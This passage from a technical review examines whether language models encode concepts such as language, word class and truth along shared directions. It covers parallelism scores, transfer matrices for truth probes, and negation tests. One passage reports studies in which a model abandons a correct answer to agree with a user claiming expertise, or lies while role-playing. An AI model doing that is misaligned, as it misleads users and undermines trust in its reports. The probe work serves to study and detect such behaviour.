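With 80 pairs, a PS of 0.207 becomes 0.47. Even completely unrelated differences would score 0.11, because each one contributes to the mean.

The choice of words limits what the Gemma result can show. Spelling often reveals which language a word is from, and a new pair of words can differ by the same letters or endings as the training pairs. Some pairs, such as "metal" in the English–Spanish list, are the same word in both languages, so any probe must get one of the two labels wrong. Closely related languages share more spellings, which may be one reason accuracy for French–Spanish was only 85%.

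### Correct pairs and shuffled pairs

The probe is trained on 80 words labeled by language, with no information about which words are translations of each other. Shuffling the translation pairs would change PS but not the probe's training data. The probe therefore tests whether the languages are separable along a direction that works for new words, while PS measures whether the shift from a word to its own translation is consistent.

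Fournier and colleagues separated these questions in older word vectors, which assign each word a single vector regardless of context. Their "offset concentration score" has the same formula as PS for word pairs. If country names occupy one region and capitals another, the step from France to Beijing will point in roughly the same direction as the step from China to Paris, even though neither is a step from a country to its own capital. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared correct pairs with shuffled ones for 40 relations of up to 50 pairs each. They also computed a pairing consistency score, the AUROC for telling the cosines of correct pairs from those of shuffled pairs. For word2vec vectors, the averages were:

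| Type of relation | PS, correct pairs | PS, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as singular to plural | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic facts, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and similar | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The encyclopedic relations have nearly the same PS as Gemma's bilingual concepts, but most of that score remains when the pairs are shuffled. Pairs of random words scored zero, so they are too weak a baseline for the claim that a relation is a constant shift. *When Language Representations Interact* uses that baseline for 28 pairs of languages in three models. It projects each translation pair's difference in unembedding vectors onto the average direction of the other pairs. The projections are mostly positive, though weaker for related languages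 such as Dutch and Swedish, while random differences centre on zero. This is good evidence for a language direction, but it doesn't show that the direction leads from a word to its own translation, because the random differences do not run from one language to the other. Shuffling the translations would test that, both in these three models and in Gemma.

### Removing a nonlinearity

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the differences more parallel. For an idealized network of unlimited width, they prove that two common nonlinear functions multiply PS by a factor between 0 and 1, so neither can raise a positive score. They then tested a similar idea on Gemma. They removed only the nonlinearity in the last block's MLP module, just before the activations they measured, replacing it with the identity function.

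PS rose for all 18 concepts, and its average went from 0.207 to 0.242. This agrees with the theory, although 15 of the concepts have English on one side and so are not independent tests. Average probe accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and accuracy fell only for French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

The evidence for better probes is much weaker. Each concept has 80 test words, so the average gain is less than one correct word per concept, and the French–Spanish loss is one word. All the accuracies come from a single split of the pairs. Better alignment may not be the main cause of the gain. In the example above, raising PS to 0.242 by shortening w improves the accuracy of a probe trained on 40 pairs by only 0.1 points. A larger gap between the languages, relative to the spread of the words, would raise accuracy more.

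### Item, class and interaction

Words in isolation leave out much of what a language model does with them. Houghton and colleagues studied words in sentences, using word forms that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split the averages into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall mean. The item part α(i) is what "walk" has in both classes, the class part β(c) is what all verbs share, and the interaction γ(i, c) is what is left for "walk" as a verb. This is the same expansion as for the 2×2 grid, with many words in place of the second variable's two values. Each part's share is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared lengths of α, β and γ.

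They used 78 forms that occur as nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as subjects and objects. The six models were three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM, which learned from about a hundredth as much text. For the largest model in each family, the shares at the final layer were as follows, with the PS they imply in the last column:

| Classes | Model | Item | Class | Interaction | Implied PS |
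|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 0.843 | 0.049 | 0.108 | 0.30 |
| Noun, verb | Pythia-1.4B | 0.670 | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.24 |
| Subject, object | OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 0.894 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| Subject, object | Pythia-1.4B | 0.828 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.44 |

In simulated data with no interaction, at least 768 dimensions and 24 occurrences of each word per class, the measured interaction stayed below 0.01 in all but 2.5% of runs. Fewer occurrences make the estimate noisier. With only ten, and with much narrower layers included, the 95th percentile was 0.064. The real words had typical counts of 15 to 19, so the noun–verb interactions are well above the values simulated without an interaction, but the smallest subject–object interaction, 0.047, is less certain. For the class part, the 95th percentile was 0.008 even with ten occurrences. At the embedding layer, which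 serves as a baseline because the model has not yet used the context, the interaction share was below 0.01 in every case.

To get from shares to PS, write B for the class share, G for the interaction share and n for the number of words. The coding direction for one word is 2(u + wᵢ), as in the bilingual example, but the interactions now sum to zero over the words by construction. Two different wᵢ therefore have a slightly negative dot product on average. If the coding directions have similar lengths,

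PS ≈ (B − G/(n − 1)) / (B + G)

With two words this is (B − G)/(B + G), the formula for the running example, and it approaches B/(B + G) as the number of words grows. The size of the item share has no effect. Equal class and interaction shares give a PS of 0 with two words but nearly 0.5 with 78, so a PS from a small grid cannot be compared directly with one from a long list of words.

Across the six models, the implied PS ranges from 0.24 to 0.40 for nouns and verbs, and from 0.35 to 0.51 for subjects and objects. These values all exceed Gemma's average for the bilingual concepts. A shared class direction should therefore partly transfer to new words, even where the interaction is three times as large as the class effect. Accuracy on individual sentences would also depend on the context, which accounts for more than half of the variance in a word's activations.

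The scale of the axes matters here too, because Houghton and colleagues z-score each dimension. Without z-scoring, the noun–verb class share in Pythia-1.4B rises from 0.086 to 0.124 and the interaction hardly changes, which would raise the implied PS from about 0.25 to 0.33.

They conclude that word representations are both abstract and holistic, meaning that the models represent what verbs have in common as well as something specific to "walk" as a verb. Their best evidence for the word-specific part comes from removing the shared class direction from the activations, then training a separate probe for each word to tell its two classes apart. In Pythia-1.4B, these probes averaged 94% accuracy for nouns and verbs and 84% for subjects and objects, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels. A good deal of class information therefore lies outside the shared direction.

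A probe for "walk" could just detect the words before it, such as "the" or "to". To check this, Houghton and colleagues predicted each word's interaction from the activation at the preceding token, using a linear map fitted on other words. This accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer, and a nonlinear map changed that by at most 0.03. So most of the interaction is not simply copied from the preceding activation, although attention can also bring in information from earlier tokens.

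### How a change of context moves words

The variable can also be the context, with the word held fixed. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that emphasized, for example, a typical situation or the feelings a word evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five templates minus its activation in the neutral one. This displacement is therefore a coding direction for context.

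Hu and colleagues report that each word moves in its own direction. In four models, at three depths each, the leading principal component of the displacement directions explained only 7.3% to 14.6% of their variance. This does not rule out a large shared shift, because principal component analysis removes any shift common to all words before measuring variance. If every word moved by the same long vector plus a short random one, the displacements would be almost parallel, but the leading component could still explain very little of the variance.

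Their more informative statistic is the average squared angle between a word's displacement and the central direction. It was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, so a typical word is 38 to 50 degrees from the central direction, compared with about 90 degrees for a random direction. If all the words were at the typical angle, PS would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6. A single offset would then account for about half of the squared displacement, and a probe could probably recognize the template for words it had never seen. Part of that offset may have little to do with meaning, since the templates differ in length and wording, which affects all the words.

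The other half has structure. Hu and colleagues found that abstract words deviated more from the central direction than concrete ones, with rank correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with similar displacements in one model also tend to have similar displacements in another. The researchers predicted held-out words' displacements as weighted averages of other words' displacements, with weights taken from a different model. After they subtracted the mean displacement, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction, whereas shuffled weights gave cosines near zero.

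In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) changed the question a model received about the same text or image, for instance from a story's topic to its emotion. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from the old activations to the new ones and tested them on held-out inputs. Here too, adding the same vector for every input explained more of the change than any later refinement. But a constant shift leaves all distances between stories the same, so it cannot group them by emotion. An affine map, which combines a shift with a linear transformation, was the first to come close to the grouping under the new question. Substituting the shifted activations into the model already moved its answers toward the new question, and the more flexible maps moved them further.

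This suggests a better approximation than a single offset:

displacement of word i ≈ b + A·hᵢ

where hᵢ is the word's original activation, b is the shared offset and A is a matrix that is the same for all words. If A·hᵢ is large, PS will be low, even if the formula predicts every displacement exactly. An interaction can therefore follow a general rule without being the same vector for each word.

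Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, found a rule for predicting how a concept shifts activations in short lists of words. They gave models four words from one category, such as sports, and measured how the first three changed the activation of the fourth. After subtracting the average displacement over all lists, they used one linear map to predict the remainder from the average embedding of the four words. At most layers, its predictions for new lists from the training categories reached more than 80% of the ceiling, which was the similarity between displacements for the same words in different orders. A pure rotation did much worse, and a nonlinear network did no better. The linear map also worked for categories left out of its training, so Lepori and colleagues could predict a new category's shift without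 first measuring its coding direction.

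## Truth probes tested on new topics and tasks

Training a truth probe on statements about cities and testing it on statements about animals measures cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), with topic as the variable that changes. Researchers have run tests like this on language models since 2023, mainly to find out whether a probe could work as a general detector of false statements, though they rarely use the neuroscientists' names for the scores. Some conclude that models have one general truth direction, while others conclude that each task has its own.

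### Truth and topic as a grid

With k topics, truth and topic form a grid of 2k conditions, such as "true and about cities". Researchers usually present the results as a transfer matrix, with a row for each training topic and a column for each test topic. The diagonal contains decoding accuracies. The average of the other cells is CCGP in Alleman and colleagues' strict version, where each probe is trained on a single pair of conditions. Training on all topics but one makes the test easier, because the probe can average out what is peculiar to each topic.

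Comparing truth directions by cosine is close to computing the parallelism score (PS). A difference-of-means probe for one topic points along that topic's coding direction, so the average cosine between different topics' probes is the PS. Many studies instead compare logistic regression weights, which can have a low cosine even when the coding directions are parallel.

Truth studies usually test only the split between true and false statements, although six topics make 12 conditions and 462 balanced dichotomies. The most useful dichotomies to add would be those that reverse the label for some topics, such as "true about cities or false about animals". There are 32 labelings of this kind, including truth itself. If probes can fit the other 31 as well as they fit truth, then a truth probe's success on all six topics at once is not evidence of a shared direction.

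Few studies average over every split. With six topics, holding out one true and one false condition gives 36 splits, but only six hold out the same topic on both sides. Skipping the other 30 makes sense because a probe could rely on the topic in those splits, just as a context probe could rely on the pseudowords in Zeng and Wang's task. Averaging over all six matched splits would still prevent judgments based on one favourable pair of topics.

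Without a geometric null model, researchers compare transfer scores with 0.5, which makes weak transfer look meaningful. If the truth directions of different topics were random vectors in a space with 100 effective dimensions, the cosines between them would have a standard deviation of 0.1. With the separation and noise of the flat square, a cosine of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 0.61, so about one pair of topics in six would score at least that high by chance.

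### Early transfer tests

Azaria and Mitchell introduced a design that later tests followed in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected true and false statements on six topics and trained a small neural network on the activations, holding out each topic in turn for testing. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) count this among the promising early results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, because the classifiers accurately judged statements on the held-out topic.

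*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler data sets, each with one template and one topic, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or comparisons of numbers. The axis separating true from false statements aligned across data sets "often, but not always". In LLaMA-2-13B, the axes for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" pointed in opposite directions, which corresponds to a PS near −1, but in LLaMA-2-70B they pointed in the same direction.

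Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes might be detecting likely text instead of truth, which topic transfer cannot reveal. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement correlated with the probability the model gave it (r = 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words). A probe for likely text would therefore transfer between these topics and look like a truth probe. To distinguish the two, they used 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings.

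The results were much worse when the format changed along with the topic. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on eight data sets of short answers, summaries and sentence completions. They then trained on 41 data sets from other tasks. Their accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, in percent, were:

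| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other data sets | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 data sets from other tasks | The same eight | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| All 49 data sets | The same eight | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The variety of training data sets mattered more than the number of examples in each, since ten examples per data set worked about as well as 800. The difference-of-means probe lost only about one point of accuracy when its training data excluded the eight test data sets. This is good evidence that unseen tasks share a component with the training tasks, though a weak one, since the probe's accuracy was 70%. Asking the model directly whether the answers were correct gave 64.8% accuracy.

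Part of the shared component may be writing style. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many of the data sets, so a probe that detected its style could transfer between them. This cannot explain the 73.1% on Story Cloze, where the wrong endings are part of the original data set. Liu and colleagues probed the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, where probes scored at least three points lower.

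### New formats and altered text

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements about six topics, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe scored above 0.5 on these compound statements for every topic. Scores for "or" were lower on three topics: animals, chemical elements and Spanish words. Across eight Llama models, probes transferred better to compound statements in models with greater general ability. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements separated clearly at a particular depth only for Spanish words, so that model may represent truth separately for each topic.

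The same probes also scored above chance on summaries, trivia, multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage. Giving the model a few worked examples first generally helped, and errors in some of those examples made almost no difference on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The probes seem to respond to the final answer, with the earlier ones serving as context.

On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements beat probes trained on MMLU itself. This result reflects the MMLU training data more than the generality of truth. Bao and colleagues' sample gives only about 4,000 training examples, few enough for a linear probe on 4,096 dimensions to memorize. The MMLU-trained probes' score is therefore not an upper bound on how well probes trained on other data can do on MMLU.

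The summaries have a different weakness. The true ones came from the original data set and the false ones from a separate collection of hallucinated summaries, so any difference in style between the two sources also predicts the label.

Bao and colleagues also used a transferred probe to filter trivia answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but also accepted about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe's ranking of answers was informative, but the usual threshold did not transfer well, so a stricter one might do better.

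Probes trained and tested on animal statements had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a model with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. This is evidence that the labels do not follow from simple surface cues within that topic. The random-weight result is not a baseline for transfer between formats, where Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

A probe can also fail on a new kind of text because truth can no longer be decoded from the model's activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering statements with typos, stray punctuation, "Yoda" word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested their probes on the same altered text, so their results measure decoding accuracy, not transfer. On simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and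 the score fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation also lowered the score sharply, but without making the text less predictable.

Haller and colleagues summarize each decline as a slope. For simple statements and a nonlinear probe, the slope was −0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, −1.53 in the 70B version and −0.07 in Gemma-3-4B. These slopes are hard to interpret, partly because Haller and colleagues call them standardized. With a single predictor, a fully standardized slope cannot exceed 1 in size, and the 70B model's does. A flat slope could also mean either that the probe is very robust or that it never worked. The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3-4B, for example, was zero to two decimals on all four data sets. Haller and colleagues excluded a 1B Llama model from their comparison of sizes for a similar reason, as its AUROC was only 0.59 before any alteration.

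Their main result still matters for CCGP, because a truth probe trained on clean text will fail if typos make a city's name unrecognizable, regardless of the geometry of the activations.

### Difficulty

Changing the format often makes a statement harder to judge as well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, separated the two by keeping the subject fixed and adding steps. They used two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, and nine tasks:

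| Task | Statement to judge |
|---|---|
| F0 | The location of one city |
| F1 | The same, with "not" |
| F2 | The locations of two cities, joined by "and" |
| F3 | How many of two listed cities are in a given country |
| F4 | How many of five listed cities are in a given country |
| F5 | How many of six listed cities are in each of two countries |
| A1, A2, A3 | An equation with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52 |

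False equations were off by no more than 10, so a rough estimate would not expose them. The probes used the last token of the statement, and the main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 25 of 32. A probe trained on F0 transferred well to F1 and F2 at that layer but failed on the negated statements in early layers.

Probe transfer was more closely related to task difficulty than to subject. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements (F0 to F2). But a probe trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on F4, even though both tasks ask how many cities are in a country. Decoding accuracy for counting dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, then changed little with a fourth or fifth. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, much as in F2, and does not have to count.

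F4 is the most informative case because a probe trained on it can still detect truth, with an AUROC of 0.82. The F3 probe reaches only 0.57 on F4. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, it captures about a fifth of the separation between true and false statements that the F4 probe achieves. Under the transfer formula of Yang and colleagues, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2 between the two tasks' coding directions after allowing for noise. Weak truth information in F4 therefore cannot alone explain the F3 probe's failure, since the probe's direction is mostly wrong for that task.

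The results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. Probes trained on A1 did worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and probes trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3. But when the model was asked to judge correctness, even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59 on A3 itself. Because the probe could read out so little, low transfer is almost no evidence of how the activations are arranged. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge these equations correctly in their answers.

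Length could also explain the drop, as they acknowledge. Harder statements contain more tokens, and F4 and F5 end in a list of cities, while F0 ends in a country. Padding the easy statements with irrelevant cities would show how much of the drop comes from length. The boundary at three cities is some evidence against a pure length effect, because a fourth and fifth city also lengthen the statement.

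### Instructions

Most truth studies show the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. The truth directions for bare and instructed statements had low cosine similarity in early and middle layers, and for the simple city statements they became almost perpendicular. Directions from different wordings of the instruction were closely aligned.

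The instruction also improved some transfer. On the simple city statements, probes trained on one-step arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and those trained on two-step arithmetic, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. Both still transferred poorly to the harder counting tasks. In the Gemma models, the instruction instead improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simple city statements, so its effect depends on the model family.

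Their controls suggest that the change in direction and the improvement in transfer have different causes. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions again closely matched those for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with an irrelevant sentence, the cosines with bare statements were still low, though higher than with the question. Much of the change in direction therefore comes from reading the activations at a cue for an answer instead of at the end of a statement. The irrelevant sentence did not improve transfer, so the improvement seems to depend on asking the model to judge.

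A probe trained on bare statements can fail when the same facts are presented with instructions, and performance dropped sharply at some layers for F0 and F1. The prompt is therefore another variable to include in a CCGP design.

### Low cosines between tasks

Azizian and colleagues make the strongest case for separate truth directions. They gave models questions from seven tasks: three sets of general knowledge questions, reading comprehension, biology and two sets of arithmetic problems. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred among the sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between factual questions and biology or arithmetic.

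Whether a model's own answer is correct is a different variable from whether a statement it reads is true. A probe may predict errors by detecting questions that are hard for the model, and the signs of difficulty probably differ between biology and arithmetic. If an error-predicting probe fails to transfer between subjects, that is therefore weaker evidence about how the model represents truth.

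Azizian and colleagues describe most pairs of probes as nearly orthogonal, but they use a loose standard, a cosine below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of more than 60 degrees. Probes for the bilingual concepts in Gemma transferred well at a much lower average cosine. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines for three benchmarks in five models, with none above 0.31 and most below 0.17 in absolute value. In a space with 100 effective dimensions, cosines up to 0.17 would be unremarkable for random directions, but 0.31 would be unusual.

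Across their 42 combinations of training and test task, Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the cosine and the transfer score. The combinations are not independent, because each cosine counts twice, once for each direction of transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the correlation is modest because the ordinary cosine is a poor measure. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but fewer than 100 effective ones, so thousands of dimensions that hardly vary can dominate the cosine between two sets of weights. They weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

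w_A·Σ·w_B / √( (w_A·Σ·w_A)(w_B·Σ·w_B) )

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes. For pairs of truth data sets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of domains.

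Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of this close fit to future work, but much of the fit follows from the formula, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If probe B separates true from false almost perfectly in its own domain, a probe whose outputs correlate strongly with B's there must also separate them well. The weighted cosine therefore restates transfer more than it explains it, and computing it requires a probe already trained on the test domain. It does show that low cosines between raw weights are poor evidence for separate truth directions. If two domains have the same covariance and their probes fully account for it, the weighted cosine also equals the cosine between their coding directions after whitening. In that case, PS on whitened activations should predict transfer better than a comparison of raw weights.

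### One truth direction, several, or a spectrum

Each account of how models represent truth predicts a different transfer matrix. If a model has one general truth direction, every cell should be about as high as the diagonal, whereas if it has a separate direction for each domain, only the diagonal should be high. Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum, in which some directions work for every domain, some for a few and some for only one. This predicts good transfer within blocks of related domains and worse transfer between them.

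A small calculation makes the predictions concrete. Suppose six domains each have a coding direction of length 2, with noise of 0.5, and the researcher uses difference-of-means probes with re-centred thresholds. For the spectrum, let the domains form two blocks of three, with cosines of 0.6 inside a block and 0.1 between blocks. The accuracies are:

| Account | One domain to another in its block | One domain to another block | Five domains to the sixth | All six domains, tested on each |
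|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general direction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Six perpendicular directions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Spectrum | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The last column is the least useful. Even when the six directions are perpendicular, their sum points partly along each one, so a probe trained on everything works fairly well everywhere. With noise of 0.1, the probe's accuracy would be 1.00 in all three rows.

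As part of their evidence, Ying and colleagues tested probes on statements from five domains of truth, which were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one domain transferred well to the other four, but had AUROCs of around 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, so they conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails.

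The probe had training examples from every domain, so this result measures decoding accuracy, not transfer. The second kind of lying further weakens the inference. Its labels are the reverse of factual truth, and a probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. The combined probe succeeded even with truth reversed in this one domain, which should be hard if success depended on a shared direction for factual truth. The probe could use the prompt to act dishonestly to distinguish this domain from the others. The direction might also represent honesty in a broader sense, but the combined score cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

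The word "not" could account for some of the transfer between statement types. A language model produced most of the false statements by negating true ones, often by adding "not", so the word would signal falsehood in the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements. This cue is less likely to explain transfer to the ethical statements, where the replies "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong" can each be true or false.

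Their erasure experiments are better evidence for a spectrum. They used a method called LEACE to remove everything a linear probe could use to judge one type of truth, then retrained the probes. The other types remained fully decodable, but the probes for them now transferred to some domains and failed on others. If all types shared a single direction, erasing one type would have made all of them undecodable. In a second experiment, they removed a series of directions shared by several domains and still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

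The arrangement also depends on training. Probes for four of the truth types (all but ethical) detected agreement with the user at an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The same pattern appeared in Qwen models only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. A chat model's transfer matrix may therefore be a poor guide to its base version.

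The blocks in Azizian and colleagues' matrix fit a spectrum better than their conclusion that the geometries of truth are irreconcilable. They did find that training on six tasks gave poor results on the seventh, and that no weighted combination of the six probes matched a probe trained on the target task. Liu and colleagues had more success with 41 data sets. The two results could be compatible, because a weak shared component is easy to miss with few training domains. For example, if every pair of domains had a cosine of 0.1 and noise of 0.5, a probe's accuracy on a new domain would be 58% after training on one domain, 66% after six and 72% after 41. Other differences between the studies could matter just as much, including whose answers the probes classified.

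A stricter test would hold out each domain in turn and train a probe on the remaining domains, first with the correct labels and then, as a null model, with true and false swapped in a random selection of those domains. Swapping keeps all the information within each domain and destroys only the agreement between domains. If probes trained on the correct labels transfer to the held-out domain no better than probes trained on the swapped ones, the success of a combined probe comes from adding up separate directions.

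## Truth probes tested on negated statements

Testing a truth probe on a new topic can't show whether it detects truth or only matching pairs. In every topic, an affirmative statement is true if it pairs things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and false if it doesn't. A probe for matching pairs would therefore transfer from cities to animals just as well as a probe for truth. Inserting "not" reverses the relation between matching and truth, so a test on negated statements can distinguish the two probes. This test measures the cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) of truth across polarity.

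### Truth and association

| Statement | True? | Affirmative? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no | yes |

The last column, the association between the city and the country, is the exclusive-or (XOR) of truth and polarity. Truth and association always agree in affirmative statements, so affirmative data alone cannot show which of them a probe has learned.

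Association helps language models predict the next word. Marks and Tegmark report that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. In their affirmative data sets, the probability the model gave a statement had a strong positive correlation with its truth. In the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent "close association" at a stage when it does not yet clearly represent truth.

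Each column of the table is also the XOR of the other two, so truth is the XOR of association and polarity. If a layer represents association and polarity on separate axes without combining them, the four condition means form a flat square, and no linear probe can decode truth across both polarities. Probes trained and tested within a single polarity would still be highly accurate, because association alone determines truth there. High accuracy on negated statements alone is therefore no better evidence that the layer represents truth than high accuracy on affirmative ones.

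### Scores below chance

An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks true and false statements no better than chance. If the AUROC is near 0, the probe scores almost every false statement above almost every true one, so its scores carry as much information about truth as they would with an AUROC near 1. Reversing the probe's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98.

| What the probe has learned from affirmative statements | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
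|---|---|---|
| Truth | near 1 | near 1 |
| Association | near 1 | near 0 |
| Truth and association in equal parts | near 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether a statement is both true and free of negation | near 1 | 0.5 |

An AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements is harder to interpret than one near 0. Possible explanations include that the model cannot judge negated statements, or that the probe ranks half of them correctly and the other half in reverse. Pooling affirmative and negated statements also makes a score of 0.5 ambiguous, since a pure association probe scores 0.5 on an equal mixture of the two. Researchers therefore need to report results for affirmative and negated statements separately.

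A badly placed threshold cannot explain an AUROC below chance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes this point with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates a judge's sensitivity from bias toward one answer. Bias shifts the threshold equally for all texts, so it cannot rank false statements above true ones. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a misplaced threshold can lower accuracy to 0.5, but accuracy well below 0.5 requires at least part of the ranking to be reversed.

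### Early failures on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes of the kind that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced. They trained small neural networks on late layers of LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, using affirmative statements from every topic except the one they would test. They then tested the probes on negated statements from the remaining topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In another version, they added the affirmative statements of the test topic to the training data, along with negated statements from one other topic. The accuracies were:

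| Test topic | Layer | Affirmative statements | Negated, after affirmative training only | Negated, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| Scientific facts | 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Scientific facts | 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 52 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |
| Companies | 56 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| Companies | 60 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

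Probes trained on affirmative statements had accuracies below 0.5 on negated statements in five of six cases. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation", but a probe for that property would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. Association fits accuracies of 0.37 better because it predicts accuracy below chance.

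They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" without truth labels. It trains a probe to give the two statements outputs that are far apart and add up to 1. The statements differ in both truth and polarity but have the same association, so a probe for association fails these conditions, while a probe for polarity meets them as well as a probe for truth does.

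The probes mostly detected polarity, meaning whether a statement was affirmative or negated. They classified statements as true or false with 50% to 57% accuracy, and at two of the three layers their average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and below 0.04 for negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had tried to prevent this by subtracting each polarity's mean activation. That would hide polarity from a linear probe, but the probes in these results had a hidden layer, so they may have used other differences between the two groups.

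### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negation with two directions. One is a general truth direction, t_G, which separates true from false statements of either polarity. The other, t_P, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. Both follow from the two coding directions of truth, d₊ for affirmative statements and d₋ for negated ones:

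t_G = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

t_P = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

Rearranging gives

d₊ = t_G + t_P

d₋ = t_G − t_P

In the expansion μ(a, b) = m + a·u + b·v + ab·w, t_G is 2u and t_P is 2w, so t_P is the interaction component. In statements about cities, t_P is the direction of association. Poulis and colleagues call t_P the polarity direction, which is misleading because v is the direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, and v cancels out of both coding directions.

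The cosine between the coding directions takes three steps:

1. The dot product d₊·d₋ is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², because the cross terms cancel.
2. The squared lengths of d₊ and d₋ are ‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖² ± 2·t_G·t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the last term is zero and both coding directions have the same length.
3. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives

cos(d₊, d₋) = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

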